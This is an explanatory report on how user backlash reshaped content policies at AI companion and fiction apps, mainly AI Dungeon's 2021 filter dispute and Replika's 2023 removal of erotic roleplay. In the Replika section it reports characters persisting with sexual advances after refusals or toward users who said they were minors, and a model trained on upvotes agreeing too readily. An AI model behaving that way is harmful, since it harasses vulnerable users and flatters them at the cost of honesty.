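# How user backlash in companion and fiction apps reshaped deployed content policies

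## How companion and fiction apps control what their models write

Companion apps and fiction apps are built on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely next words. In a companion app, such as Replika, a user has a continuing relationship with an AI character that serves as a friend, confidant or partner. In a fiction app, such as AI Dungeon, a user and a model write a story or play a text adventure together. Since 2021, several companies have restricted what their models may write, faced a backlash from users, and then withdrawn, narrowed or kept the rules. How long a rule lasts when paying customers dislike it depends partly on where in the product the company applies it and partly on who wanted it.

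Character.AI falls between companion apps and fiction apps. Its users create characters and publish them for other people to chat with. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) distinguishes such services, which can list hundreds of thousands of characters, from apps like Replika, which typically offer one persona. Character.AI also has guided stories with set choices, but its main activity has been open-ended chat with characters.

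Users discuss sex in public less than the reputation of these apps suggests. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for companion users, found that sexual content or erotic roleplay (sexual conversation in which user and character both play a part) was the main subject of under 8% of posts about relationships with an AI. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Forum rules and embarrassment may both lower that figure, so it is a poor guide to private use. On Character.AI, much of the activity resembles fan fiction. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) collected 2.1 million opening messages and, using a deliberately conservative count, tied roughly one character in four to an existing fictional universe or fandom. The site had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, most of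 them 24 or younger, and the average user spent over an hour a day there.

Companion and fiction apps earn much of their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, and the rest from advertising. Replika sells a Pro plan and "gems", a currency that buys clothes and personality traits for the character, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools. Some character platforms charge for a longer context window, which lets the model take more of the earlier conversation into account. Companies earn more when people keep talking, so they have a reason to limit rules that interrupt conversations. Wei and colleagues found some indirect support for this. On 13 of the 16 platforms they tested, the most popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

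### The path of a message

A content policy sets out in writing what users may ask for and what the model may produce. These policies vary in detail, and some have large gaps. AI Dungeon rates published stories by age group but sets only one limit on private play, a ban on content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Chub AI, a character platform, did not mention pornography in its terms when Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned it and three similar services, according to the regulator's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

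Software can check a user's message before the model receives it. The crudest check is a list of forbidden words. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes one on the form where Character.AI users create characters, but also reports finding a public character whose description the list should have blocked. A classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories, can partly account for meaning. In an undated post on safety, Replika lists five tags for messages: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. Each service decides separately what to do with a tagged message. Chai, another companion service, told eSafety that it sends flagged prompts to a different model, trained to reply that the text was inappropriate.

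Any such filter wrongly blocks some permitted text. Suppose that 100 messages in 100,000 break a rule, and that a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will block 95 violations and 999 permitted messages, so about nine blocks in ten are mistakes. The company can reduce these mistakes by requiring a higher confidence score before the filter acts, but then more forbidden text gets through. Fiction makes violations harder to identify. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, reports frustration with filters that cannot distinguish literal threats from pretend ones. Fiction writers quoted in the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the crossroads* complained of blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories.

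Apps also control output through the model itself. Training sets its general habits, and a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, adjusts them for the product or character. Replika's staff wrote several hundred sample answers on subjects such as abuse and discrimination and trained the model further on them. The company reports that this worked reasonably well in short exchanges but did not solve every problem. Replika also trains on users' upvotes, and admits that this can teach the model to agree with people too readily.

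A company that rents its model only partly controls this layer. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* tells players that when content is blocked, a pop-up comes from the app's own filter, while an apology in the middle of the story comes from the model.

Wei and colleagues asked characters on each platform 5,000 questions designed to elicit harmful answers. An automated judge rated an average of 65.1% of the replies unsafe, compared with 17.7% for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The general-purpose models were not playing characters, however, so the gap combines the effects of role-play and the platforms' training. The researchers also acknowledge that an unsafe answer from a fictional criminal is sometimes what the reader wants.

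Apps can also check a model's reply and block it before it reaches the user. AI Dungeon generates several candidate replies so that it can replace one that fails the filter, and players rarely see an error message. Character.AI shows a warning when it filters a reply. eSafety found that between July and September 2025, Chai did not check outputs across all its models, and Chub AI and Nomi did not fully check inputs or outputs. Existing checks may also work badly. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions in that category.

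Human review comes later than automated moderation and covers far less content. Character.AI's guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, provide for both. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Much human review starts with a user's report, but in a private chat the only person who sees the content is usually the one who asked for it. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography worldwide in those three months of 2025, a tiny number for a service of its size. Reading private text also reduces users' trust. AI Dungeon promises in *How does content moderation work?* that no human looks at private stories that trigger the filter, though players can choose to send one in if they think the filter made a mistake.

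The last step is to suspend or close an account. Apps differ on this more than the seriousness of the content would suggest. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material, which eSafety judged inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when new material of that kind appeared in the model's output, but not when it appeared only in the user's prompt. AI Dungeon does not suspend anyone for private play.

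### Why a narrow rule can change a whole character

Users who object to a new filter often complain that their character has become a different person, even in conversations that have nothing to do with the forbidden topic. This is plausible because the same model produces a character's humour, warmth and limits, so further training aimed at one of them can shift the others. Most characters also have little written down to keep them consistent. Lee and Joseph found a full definition for only 4% of the Character.AI characters they sampled, though creators may have hidden others. If the creator supplied only a greeting, nearly everything else about the character comes from the company's model and changes when the company replaces that model.

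Filters can also change a companion's tone without retraining the model. Replika uses its tags to shape replies as well as block them, so if a classifier starts tagging affectionate messages differently, the tone of replies to ordinary affection will change. Scripted answers also stay in the conversation and influence the model's next reply.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether safety training spreads beyond its target. Leading models played 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels from paragon to villain. A judging model assigned a deduction of 1 to 5 to each departure from a character's prescribed traits, depending on its severity. The final score was S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T, where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ the largest single deduction and T the number of turns the character spoke. Average scores fell from 3.21 for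 paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the steepest drop, 0.43 points, between flawed but decent characters and merely selfish ones. None of these services forbids selfishness, so the result fits the idea that safety training affects more than the content it targets. The researchers infer this cause, but the experiment does not prove it because it compares different characters, not the same model before and after safety training.

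Wei and colleagues found that characters allowed to produce adult content gave more unsafe answers overall than other characters, significantly so on five of nine platforms. Loosening one restriction seems to loosen others, though people who create adult characters may also write rougher personalities for them.

### Who can force a change

Companies write their own content rules, but often in response to outside pressure. Suppliers that rent models to apps can set conditions on their use. Techdirt, a technology news site, traces AI Dungeon's first filter to concerns raised by its supplier, OpenAI. Replika is partly exposed to the same pressure because it uses other companies' models alongside its own. Regulators can demand information or changes, though a company may choose to leave the market instead, as Chub AI did in Australia when the regulator eSafety approached it. Lawsuits can also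 influence a company before a court rules. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers while it faced lawsuits. Payment companies can refuse to process subscriptions, app stores can remove an app or raise its age rating, and investors can withhold money.

Users have fewer formal powers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a dissatisfied customer can either leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Lowenstein (2025), in an essay on the book, illustrates the difference with a restaurant. A diner who says the hamburger is overcooked makes the problem clear, though the waitress may ignore the complaint. One who never comes back does more damage, but the owner has to guess why. When leaving is easy, customers have little reason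 to complain, but loyalty keeps them from leaving.

The scheme suggests that companion users should complain longer than fiction writers before leaving. A fiction writer can copy a story into another program, but a companion's remembered history is stored on the company's servers, and no rival runs quite the same model. Users can also keep complaining online after they leave. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussion of romance with AI, found complaints about filters and policies across nine communities, including one named CharacterAIrunaways.

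### Four kinds of rule

The disputed rules differ in what they forbid and how much support they have. A ban on sexual content involving minors applies to every user. Such content is illegal in many countries, and Australian law also covers text and AI-generated material. When AI Dungeon introduced a filter for this content in 2021, much of the anger was about false positives and moderators reading private stories.

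Sexual content among adults is mostly lawful and some customers pay for it, so a company that bans it has to defend the ban as its own choice. Examples include Character.AI's filter on sexual content, and Replika's removal and partial restoration of erotic roleplay.

Some rules restrict which features minors may use. The main example is Character.AI's 2025 decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s, which Fortune (2025) called a dramatic change of policy. These rules depend on age assurance, which is any method of estimating or checking whether a user is an adult. eSafety found no robust method at any of the four services it questioned. Better checks would catch more children but would also burden adults with proving their age.

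Safeguards for users in distress change how the model responds to signs of self-harm or crisis. Replika replaces generated text with prewritten replies when it detects self-harm. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users in distress to help during the period eSafety examined. These safeguards can interfere with conversations users value, since some young Character.AI users seek out dark and emotional ones. The problem became prominent among users who treated ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, as a companion.

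### What it means for a rule to last

Durability is how far a rule survives pressure from users. It has three measures: wording (what the published policy forbids), enforcement (how reliably the company's filters, models and staff act on the policy), and coverage (the share of users the rule still applies to). These can change independently. A company may quietly relax its filter without changing the policy, or rewrite the filter to reduce false positives while still catching as much forbidden text as before.

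A hypothetical fiction app with 100,000 users bans graphic violence. After a month of protest, the company keeps the ban's wording and enforces it as strictly as before with the same filter, but exempts the 40,000 people who joined before the change. This is legacy access, a concession that lets existing customers keep what is closed to new ones. The ban now covers only 60% of users. It would also cover only 60% of the original users if the company had conceded nothing and those 40,000 people had moved to a rival with no such ban.

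## AI Dungeon's 2021 filter and how it was undone

Nick Walton wrote the first AI Dungeon for a hackathon in spring 2019, while he was a student at Brigham Young University. The game ran on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and its stories were barely coherent. A much better version followed in December, after OpenAI released a larger GPT-2. According to *2019*, an essay from the series *50 Years of Text Games*, that version ran up $50,000 in data-transfer charges in three days. Walton took it offline, founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan, and began work on a mobile app with subscriptions. By February 2020, the game had passed a million players.

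Anyone could download GPT-2, so Latitude could run its own copy, and OpenAI could not see what players wrote with it. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the model private, and customers paid to send in text and receive a continuation. That July Latitude announced Dragon, a version of GPT-3 adapted to the game and available to premium players. The stories improved greatly, but Latitude's best paid feature now depended on a supplier that could monitor the text, set conditions and cut off the service.

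OpenAI at first made little use of this power. It required most GPT-3 customers to run its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). It also promoted AI Dungeon in its marketing. Latitude had an optional safe mode. Players had reported since the game's early months that the model sometimes brought up sex unprompted and sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. In February 2021 Walton told the magazine Utah Business that the company cared more about helping players avoid unwanted content than about clamping down.

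### OpenAI's demand

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the dispute began. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed players typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, dates the problem to early 2021 and states that Latitude found players publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude was describing published stories and OpenAI was describing what players typed.

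Latitude and OpenAI agreed that this material should be prohibited. Latitude had already banned players it caught generating it, and OpenAI now added the prohibition to its content policy. Latitude said OpenAI gave it two ways to comply. It could adopt OpenAI's existing filter, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own in a very short time. Latitude chose to build one, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

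Latitude switched its filter on around April 26 as a test and did not tell players. Those who triggered it saw a message saying that the AI did not know what to say, and had to guess why. Latitude explained soon afterwards in a blog post that the test targeted sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including in fantasy settings. It promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity. In its statement, quoted by Screen Rant (2021), the company committed to both "freedom of thought and expression" and zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors.

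That compromise lasted less than two weeks. By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude must now use OpenAI's filtering technology, which Latitude had tried to avoid.

### Why the filter misfired

The filter's best-known mistake was to issue a warning when players mentioned an "8-year-old laptop." A player quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* was playing a mother, and the game blocked scenes in which she hugged her children goodbye before work. The filter also flagged the same player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. TechSpot reported that the filter flagged a question about an annoying British boy in a green jacket.

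Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes this first filter as a blocklist. The examples suggest that it flagged signs of youth near words that can be sexual, though this is a guess from the outside. TechSpot gives the laptop sentence as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", which contains an age and a phrase with a sexual meaning. The ballerina and the swear word fit the same pattern. Any rule of that kind would flag text regardless of what the age referred to, and would miss forbidden text that used none of the listed words. Players did post screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught.

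More careful matching would have removed the silliest errors, but not most false alarms, because forbidden text is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that players type 1 million inputs and 0.1% of them break the rule. A filter that catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted inputs would block 950 violations and 19,980 permitted inputs, so about 95% of its blocks would be mistakes.

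In general, if p is the share of inputs that break the rule, c the share of violations caught and f the share of permitted inputs wrongly blocked, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

Catching every violation would barely change the result, since 95.2% of flags would still be wrong. Only lowering f, the share of permitted inputs the filter blocks, would make much difference. For half the flags to be right, the filter could block no more than about one permitted input in 1,050. The result also depends on how common violations are, and no public figure exists for AI Dungeon. If 1% of inputs broke the rule, ten times the assumed share, about two-thirds of flags would still be wrong.

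A filter that wrongly flags 2% of inputs would interrupt a much larger share of stories, because each story contains many inputs. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), a security researcher's analysis of stories from that April, covers 3.9 million player inputs in 188,000 adventures, or about 21 each. If errors were random, a 2% rate would interrupt roughly 35% of innocent adventures of that length at least once. In practice, errors cluster by subject, so someone playing a parent would trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone fighting dragons might never notice it.

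Some players lost their accounts because of these mistakes. The first version of the system could ban people automatically, and Latitude admits that it wrongly banned some of them. Others lost access over text that the game had written. Players discovered that the stories Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game contained unsafe material. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had unsafe training data as well. The game therefore kept producing forbidden passages, some of which led to bans.

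Latitude's choice of stories was only part of the problem. Suchin Gururangan, a University of Washington researcher, had worked on a study in which all five language models tested could produce toxic passages when prompted with text from the web. An automatic ban treats the player as the author of everything in a story, which makes little sense when the model writes much of it.

### Who could read a private story

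Even a perfect filter would have raised privacy concerns. Latitude announced that it would review flagged content to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. On Discord, the chat service where much of the community gathered, it added that staff would stop reading if a flag looked wrong but might also look through the player's other stories if it looked right.

Walton told Vice that moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. That is hard to reconcile with the filter's error rate, because someone has to read a flagged passage to find out it is innocent. On the illustrative figures above, staff who checked every flag would read 21 innocent passages for each real violation. Latitude, which had 20 employees, later explained that OpenAI had required it to moderate stories by hand.

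Many players who objected to employees reading their stories did not object to the ban itself. Some used the game for stories as private as a diary. One of them, CabbieCat, used it to work through their own experience of childhood sexual assault. CabbieCat told Vice that the change did not feel designed to protect victims like them, and that it felt like learning "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". Another player, who explored fantasies that his wife did not share, called the reading of his stories an outrage.

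Outsiders could also have read the stories. On April 28, a day or two after the filter went live, the pseudonymous security researcher AetherDevSecOps published details of a flaw in the game's servers. The function for upvoting a story could return its whole text, even if the story was private. Because Latitude numbered stories in sequence, a program could count upwards and collect about 1,000 a minute. The flaw exposed private adventures going back to December 2019. AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it had come back.

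Latitude fixed the flaw again before the details became public. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, the company says that, as far as it knows, nobody else used the flaw, and admits that it took too long to tell players.

Before deleting the data, AetherDevSecOps counted how many adventures contained sexual language, and the result became the most widely repeated number of the affair. The researcher started with 343,000 adventures created over four days in April, removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts and everything the model had written, and kept no more than five adventures per user, which left the 188,000. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had typed at least one word that has only a sexual use, and 31.4% met this test. Including words that are sometimes innocent raised the share to 46.3%.

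The 31% is the share of adventures in which the player used a plainly sexual word at least once. It does not measure how much of the text was sexual, how many players wrote such stories, or how many stories involved minors, which was the only thing Latitude's ban covered. The researcher considered the figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But a single crude joke could put an adventure in the explicit group, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

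Several people drew conclusions that the numbers don't support. Vice wrote that roughly half of the game's content was porn, and the researcher's own report gave the figure first as almost half of adventures, then as almost half of the "userbase". Even on a cautious reading, adult sexual content was a common use of the game, which explains why so many players felt exposed. It also explains why Latitude was reluctant to adopt OpenAI's filter, since blocking all sexual content would have affected roughly a third of adventures.

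A month later, on May 27, Latitude learned that around 100 passages from players' adventures had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at the company Taskup. OpenAI had hired a firm to label examples of sexual text involving children, and that firm used Taskup. According to Latitude, OpenAI had passed on AI Dungeon text for this work without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, though that information never became public. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

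The leak undermined Walton's earlier assurance that a Latitude developer did the reviewing. Latitude could make promises about its own staff, but it did not control what happened to text once it reached its supplier, OpenAI. Latitude says it was slow to tell players about the leak because OpenAI required approval of all communications at the time, and because of advice from lawyers it has since dropped.

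### The revolt

Players showed their anger on several platforms. Utah Business reported that the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, was down to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter's launch and still falling. Memes attacking Latitude filled the game's Reddit forum. An unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively closed it to get some sleep. More than 6,000 people joined the server of NovelAI, a rival that had not yet released a test version.

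None of this shows how much money Latitude lost. Players set out to lower the game's ratings, and someone who left a bad review could keep playing. Wired reported claims of cancelled subscriptions, but Latitude gave no count. OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day at the time, so losing even a few thousand would have hurt Latitude.

Players wanted different things. Mimi, who estimated that she had written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that she and others understood why Latitude would police stories that anyone could read, but they objected to the scanning of private fiction. On Discord, a player called Wolfe argued that almost everyone accepted a ban on underage content, and that the danger was Latitude gradually extending the censorship to other subjects. That fear was reasonable, because OpenAI's filter already covered more than Latitude's policy did,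 and within days OpenAI was insisting on its filter.

Latitude said very little in public for several weeks. It also switched off Explore, the feature players used to share their stories and more than 70,000 scenarios. In an undated roadmap, Latitude later announced the return of publishing and search.

### The August 2021 agreement

In mid-August Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI's filter still checked each player's request, and if the request passed, GPT-3 wrote the next part of the story. If it failed, the game now sent it to a model that Latitude ran itself instead of blocking the player. Techdirt quotes Latitude as saying that players could now continue "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". The drawback was that Latitude's models took longer to answer.

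OpenAI's rules on adult sex and violence therefore still applied to OpenAI's model but no longer determined what people could write in the game. In the illustrative figures, 19,980 permitted inputs would now get a slower reply instead of being blocked. The 950 violations would also go to Latitude's model, so stopping them would depend on Latitude's own filtering, which it had handled badly in April.

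Latitude ended manual moderation in the same month, saying it did so because it agreed with players that the practice invaded their privacy. But Latitude also says OpenAI had required the practice. If so, agreeing with players was not enough to end it. The protests probably persuaded Latitude fairly early, but it could act on them only once it had terms that OpenAI would accept. A second model made such terms possible. Without one, Latitude could only have asked OpenAI to relax its rules or stopped offering the feature people paid for.

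A more accurate filter would not have settled the dispute. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) introduced one that was also faster and free for developers. But it checked for sexual and violent content in general, which Latitude did not want to block.

### Leaving OpenAI, and coming back

Latitude moved away from OpenAI slowly. The Verge's *AI Dungeon’s creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform* (2021) shows that subscribers were still paying for GPT-3 in December 2021. Walton said then that Latitude would probably host most of its models itself eventually. According to the undated roadmap, Griffin, the smaller of the game's two main models, already ran on GPT-J, an open model, and a new Dragon was on the way.

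AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) describes how Latitude replaced OpenAI with AI21, a competing model company. Latitude also wrote, in an account of the Taskup leak from some time after August 2022, that OpenAI was no longer its primary provider. The switch therefore happened between December 2021 and December 2022, more than six months after the revolt.

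AI21 gives two reasons for it. The first is that OpenAI's policy on violence got in the way of swords, fights and quests. AI21 had a product to sell, and it exaggerates when it calls role-play under such a policy impossible. AI Dungeon had run on GPT-3 since 2020, and since August 2021 even flagged requests had received an answer. Still, subscribers who paid for the best model had reason to complain when they were switched to a slower one in the middle of a battle.

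The other reason was money, since running the models was one of Latitude's largest costs. With AI21, it moved from a model with 178 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, to one with 17 billion. To maintain quality, the game generated several replies and picked the best. Latitude might well have made that change without any dispute over content. The company itself emphasizes a third concern, stricter privacy terms for its suppliers, and the available evidence does not show which reason mattered most.

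Latitude later used OpenAI's models again. In 2023 it made ChatGPT the default for new subscribers in place of the AI21 model, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*. It added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as an experiment in February 2024, a month after the open model Mixtral became a regular option, according to its *AI Models and Change Log*. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reports that Voyage, the role-playing platform Latitude launched in April 2026, uses Google's Gemini models.

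Latitude still rents models from very large companies that have usage rules, but its position is stronger than in 2021 because it has alternatives. If one supplier made an unwelcome demand, AI Dungeon could lose that supplier's model and keep running on the others.

### Private play in 2026

For private single-player stories, Latitude has reversed nearly everything it introduced in 2021 except the ban itself.

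| | Spring 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sex between adults, violence | Latitude allowed it, but its filter often misfired and OpenAI's was broader | Allowed, within a safety level that the player chooses |
| Human review | Staff read flagged stories and sometimes the player's other stories | None without the player's permission |
| Penalties | Flags and bans, some of them automatic | None |

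Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* apply only to what players post publicly. A published story can be mainly about consensual sex if it is labeled "Unrated". For private and unlisted stories, Latitude uses what it calls the Walls Approach, in which it limits what the model will write but takes no action against players who run into the limit. This avoids the injustice of 2021, when people lost accounts over text the model had written.

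The surviving ban covers content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying" the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's moderation help page words the ban slightly more narrowly, leaving out "suggesting". An older Latitude help page, *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?*, describes a much broader filter that looks for anything that may break the Community Guidelines, even in private stories. The current guidelines are more recent and contradict that page.

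Players now choose how much else to filter. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* describes three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, which correspond roughly to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Safe is the default. The game sends each reply to Hive, an outside company whose software scores it against the player's chosen level. Walton had described this approach to Utah Business in February 2021, two months before OpenAI's demand superseded it.

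Privacy has improved, but private text is still sent to other systems. Latitude encrypts stored stories, but the game has to decrypt the relevant parts before the model can use them to generate the next passage. Hive also receives the model's replies, which Latitude says are deleted immediately. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* lists two cases in which staff see what a player has typed: when the player gives permission during a support request, and when the player sends feedback through "Improve the AI", which includes the current prompt.

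Latitude kept the same division between private and public on Voyage, where it was free to write new rules. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* exempt private worlds from moderation and repeat the ban on sexual exploitation of children. They are stricter than AI Dungeon's guidelines for published worlds, where they ban all explicit sexual content.

The ban on sexual content involving minors has survived intact, judging by the policy's wording and the share of users it covers. OpenAI demanded it, Latitude agreed with it, and many of the angriest players accepted it. Latitude's enforcement is much harder to judge. The company says on its help pages that players now rarely have trouble with the filters, which is evidence of fewer false alarms but doesn't show how much forbidden text gets through. Latitude itself has less information than it did in 2021, because no employee reviews the cases in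 which the filter acts. Players can also keep trying to get past the filter without consequence.

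## Replika's removal and partial return of sexual roleplay

Replika's 2023 dispute was about lawful sexual conversation with adults, which the company had been selling, whereas AI Dungeon's surviving ban concerned children. Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, removed the feature in early February without announcing it. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had opened accounts before February 1 switch back to the old version, but kept the restriction for newer users.

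### How romance became a paid feature

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, says she built Replika to bring back a friend she had lost. She told Reuters, in Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), that users then started sexual conversations on their own. Kuyda dated the shift towards romance to around 2018, when Luka developed a system that generated replies, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Luka considered limiting romantic conversations even then, but decided against it because users said the conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

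Luka later charged for sexual roleplay. For $69.99 a year, a subscriber could make the character a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* listed sexting among the paid features. The free version could be very strict. Dabb (2022) describes a user who typed that he was gently squeezing his character's arm and was told that this conversation was not available for his relationship status, so the filter also promoted the subscription.

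Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and was its head of AI, told Reuters that the company put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it realized this could bring in subscriptions. Rodichev was running another chatbot company when he said this. Kuyda denied that Replika had lured anyone with promises of sex.

Luka's advertisements make Kuyda's denial hard to accept. According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, the ads promoted the subscription with "NSFW" (not suitable for work) content and "spicy selfies", and often targeted people without partners. Users collected the ads and posted them as proof. Kuyda told Reuters that the company had run the "NSFW" ads only briefly, during an experiment with sending users pictures. She did not consider the pictures sexual because the characters were not fully naked, and she said most of the advertising presented Replika as a helpful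 friend. On February 3, 2023, a Reddit account in her name announced that the campaigns had ended and called the test "unfortunate". But Vice described the selfies as a key point in many ads for yearly subscriptions, so customers had good reason to think they were paying for sexual content.

Other users were getting unwanted sexual messages. Motherboard reported that such complaints went back to 2021. Some reviewers wrote that the character kept making advances after they had refused or said they were underage, including in the free version. Futurism noticed that many of the one-star reviews dated from a single month, around when Luka increased its advertising. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) brought the complaints to a wider public that January.

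Later research gives a rough idea of how many people complained. Turney (2025), in *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, reports that a study of more than 150,000 American reviews in Google's app store found around 800 such cases, or about one review in 190. This ratio doesn't measure the share of users affected, because most people never write a review and those who do are often the angriest.

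Replika's training on users' reactions may have contributed to the unwanted sexual messages. If subscribers in romantic relationships with their Replikas rewarded sexual replies, a model that served everyone could have become more sexual with people who wanted a friend. Luka has not confirmed this, and its filters should have caught many of these messages in the free version.

### The Italian order

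Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered Luka on February 2, 2023 to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Replika cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order closed the service there. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* relied on press reports of tests and on the regulator's own checks. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who then said they were children, and the character kept giving replies that the Garante considered plainly unsuitable. The app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and up, but its terms of service barred only children under 13 and allowed older teenagers with a parent's permission.

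The Garante also had objections unrelated to sex. Replika's privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data. Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for using that data, because minors in Italy cannot make such a contract. Luka also advertised the app as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, which the Garante believed increased the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

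The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to answer the allegations. Ignoring the order could bring criminal penalties and a fine, which Vice put at $21.5 million. Luka told Reuters that March that it had 250,000 paying subscribers. If all of them had paid the yearly price, they would have brought in about $17.5 million a year, less than the possible fine.

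The Garante's order applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to stop Replika from having sexual conversations with adults. Luka blocked access from Italy and reported this to the regulator on March 3.

### Seven weeks without an explanation

The Garante announced its order on February 3, and users began to report changes soon after. Some characters refused sexual roleplay, others changed the subject, and many gave the stock reply "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." ThePrint reported that within days users in all countries were describing the same changes. Luka published no patch notes, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*.

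Luka's enforcement was unannounced and inconsistent. When Vice tested the app on a Tuesday that month, the selfies were gone and the character mostly deflected requests for sex, but the next day it suggested a make-out session. Travis Butterworth, a customer in Denver who considered himself married to his character, Lily Rose, told Reuters that he would see glimpses of her old self before she turned cold again. He attributed this to further updates to the code, though a filter that caught only some messages would have looked the same to him.

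Users had to work out the policy from such changes and from rumour. The administrator of a Facebook group told members that erotic roleplay was "dead" and attributed this to Luka. Kuyda wrote on Reddit that "additional safety measures and filters" would support more types of friendship, but she did not say what they blocked. Some subscribers got refunds. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines, and researchers later studied the users' distress.

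A few weeks after the change, Kuyda told Motherboard that Replika was never meant to be erotic. By March 18 she had confirmed to Reuters that the app no longer allowed adult content. She wanted to limit it to "PG-13 romance", a reference to the American film rating for stories that may be unsuitable for younger children.

On Friday, March 24, Kuyda partly reversed the decision. In posts on Facebook and Reddit, she acknowledged that the February update had taken away the characters' personalities and that the abrupt change had hurt people. Only users who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the January models in the app's settings. For later customers, Luka planned a separate app for romantic relationships, which it would develop with psychologists and relationship experts.

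### Why Luka removed it

Kuyda told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian order or with pressure from investors. She said she felt a need to set safety and ethical standards before anyone forced the company to.

The dates count against her, because users noticed the change within days of the order, and Luka later chose February 1, the day before the Garante acted, as the cut-off for old accounts. The Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarizes a letter of March 31, 2023 in which Luka asked the regulator to lift the block and listed the limit on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken in response to the order.

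The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that wants a regulator to relent will mention every helpful change, whatever the reason for it. The order also doesn't explain why Luka changed the app everywhere. Replika was already closed in Italy, so filtering conversations outside Italy didn't help Luka comply with Italian law. Luka may have feared that other regulators would follow, but nobody at the company has said so publicly.

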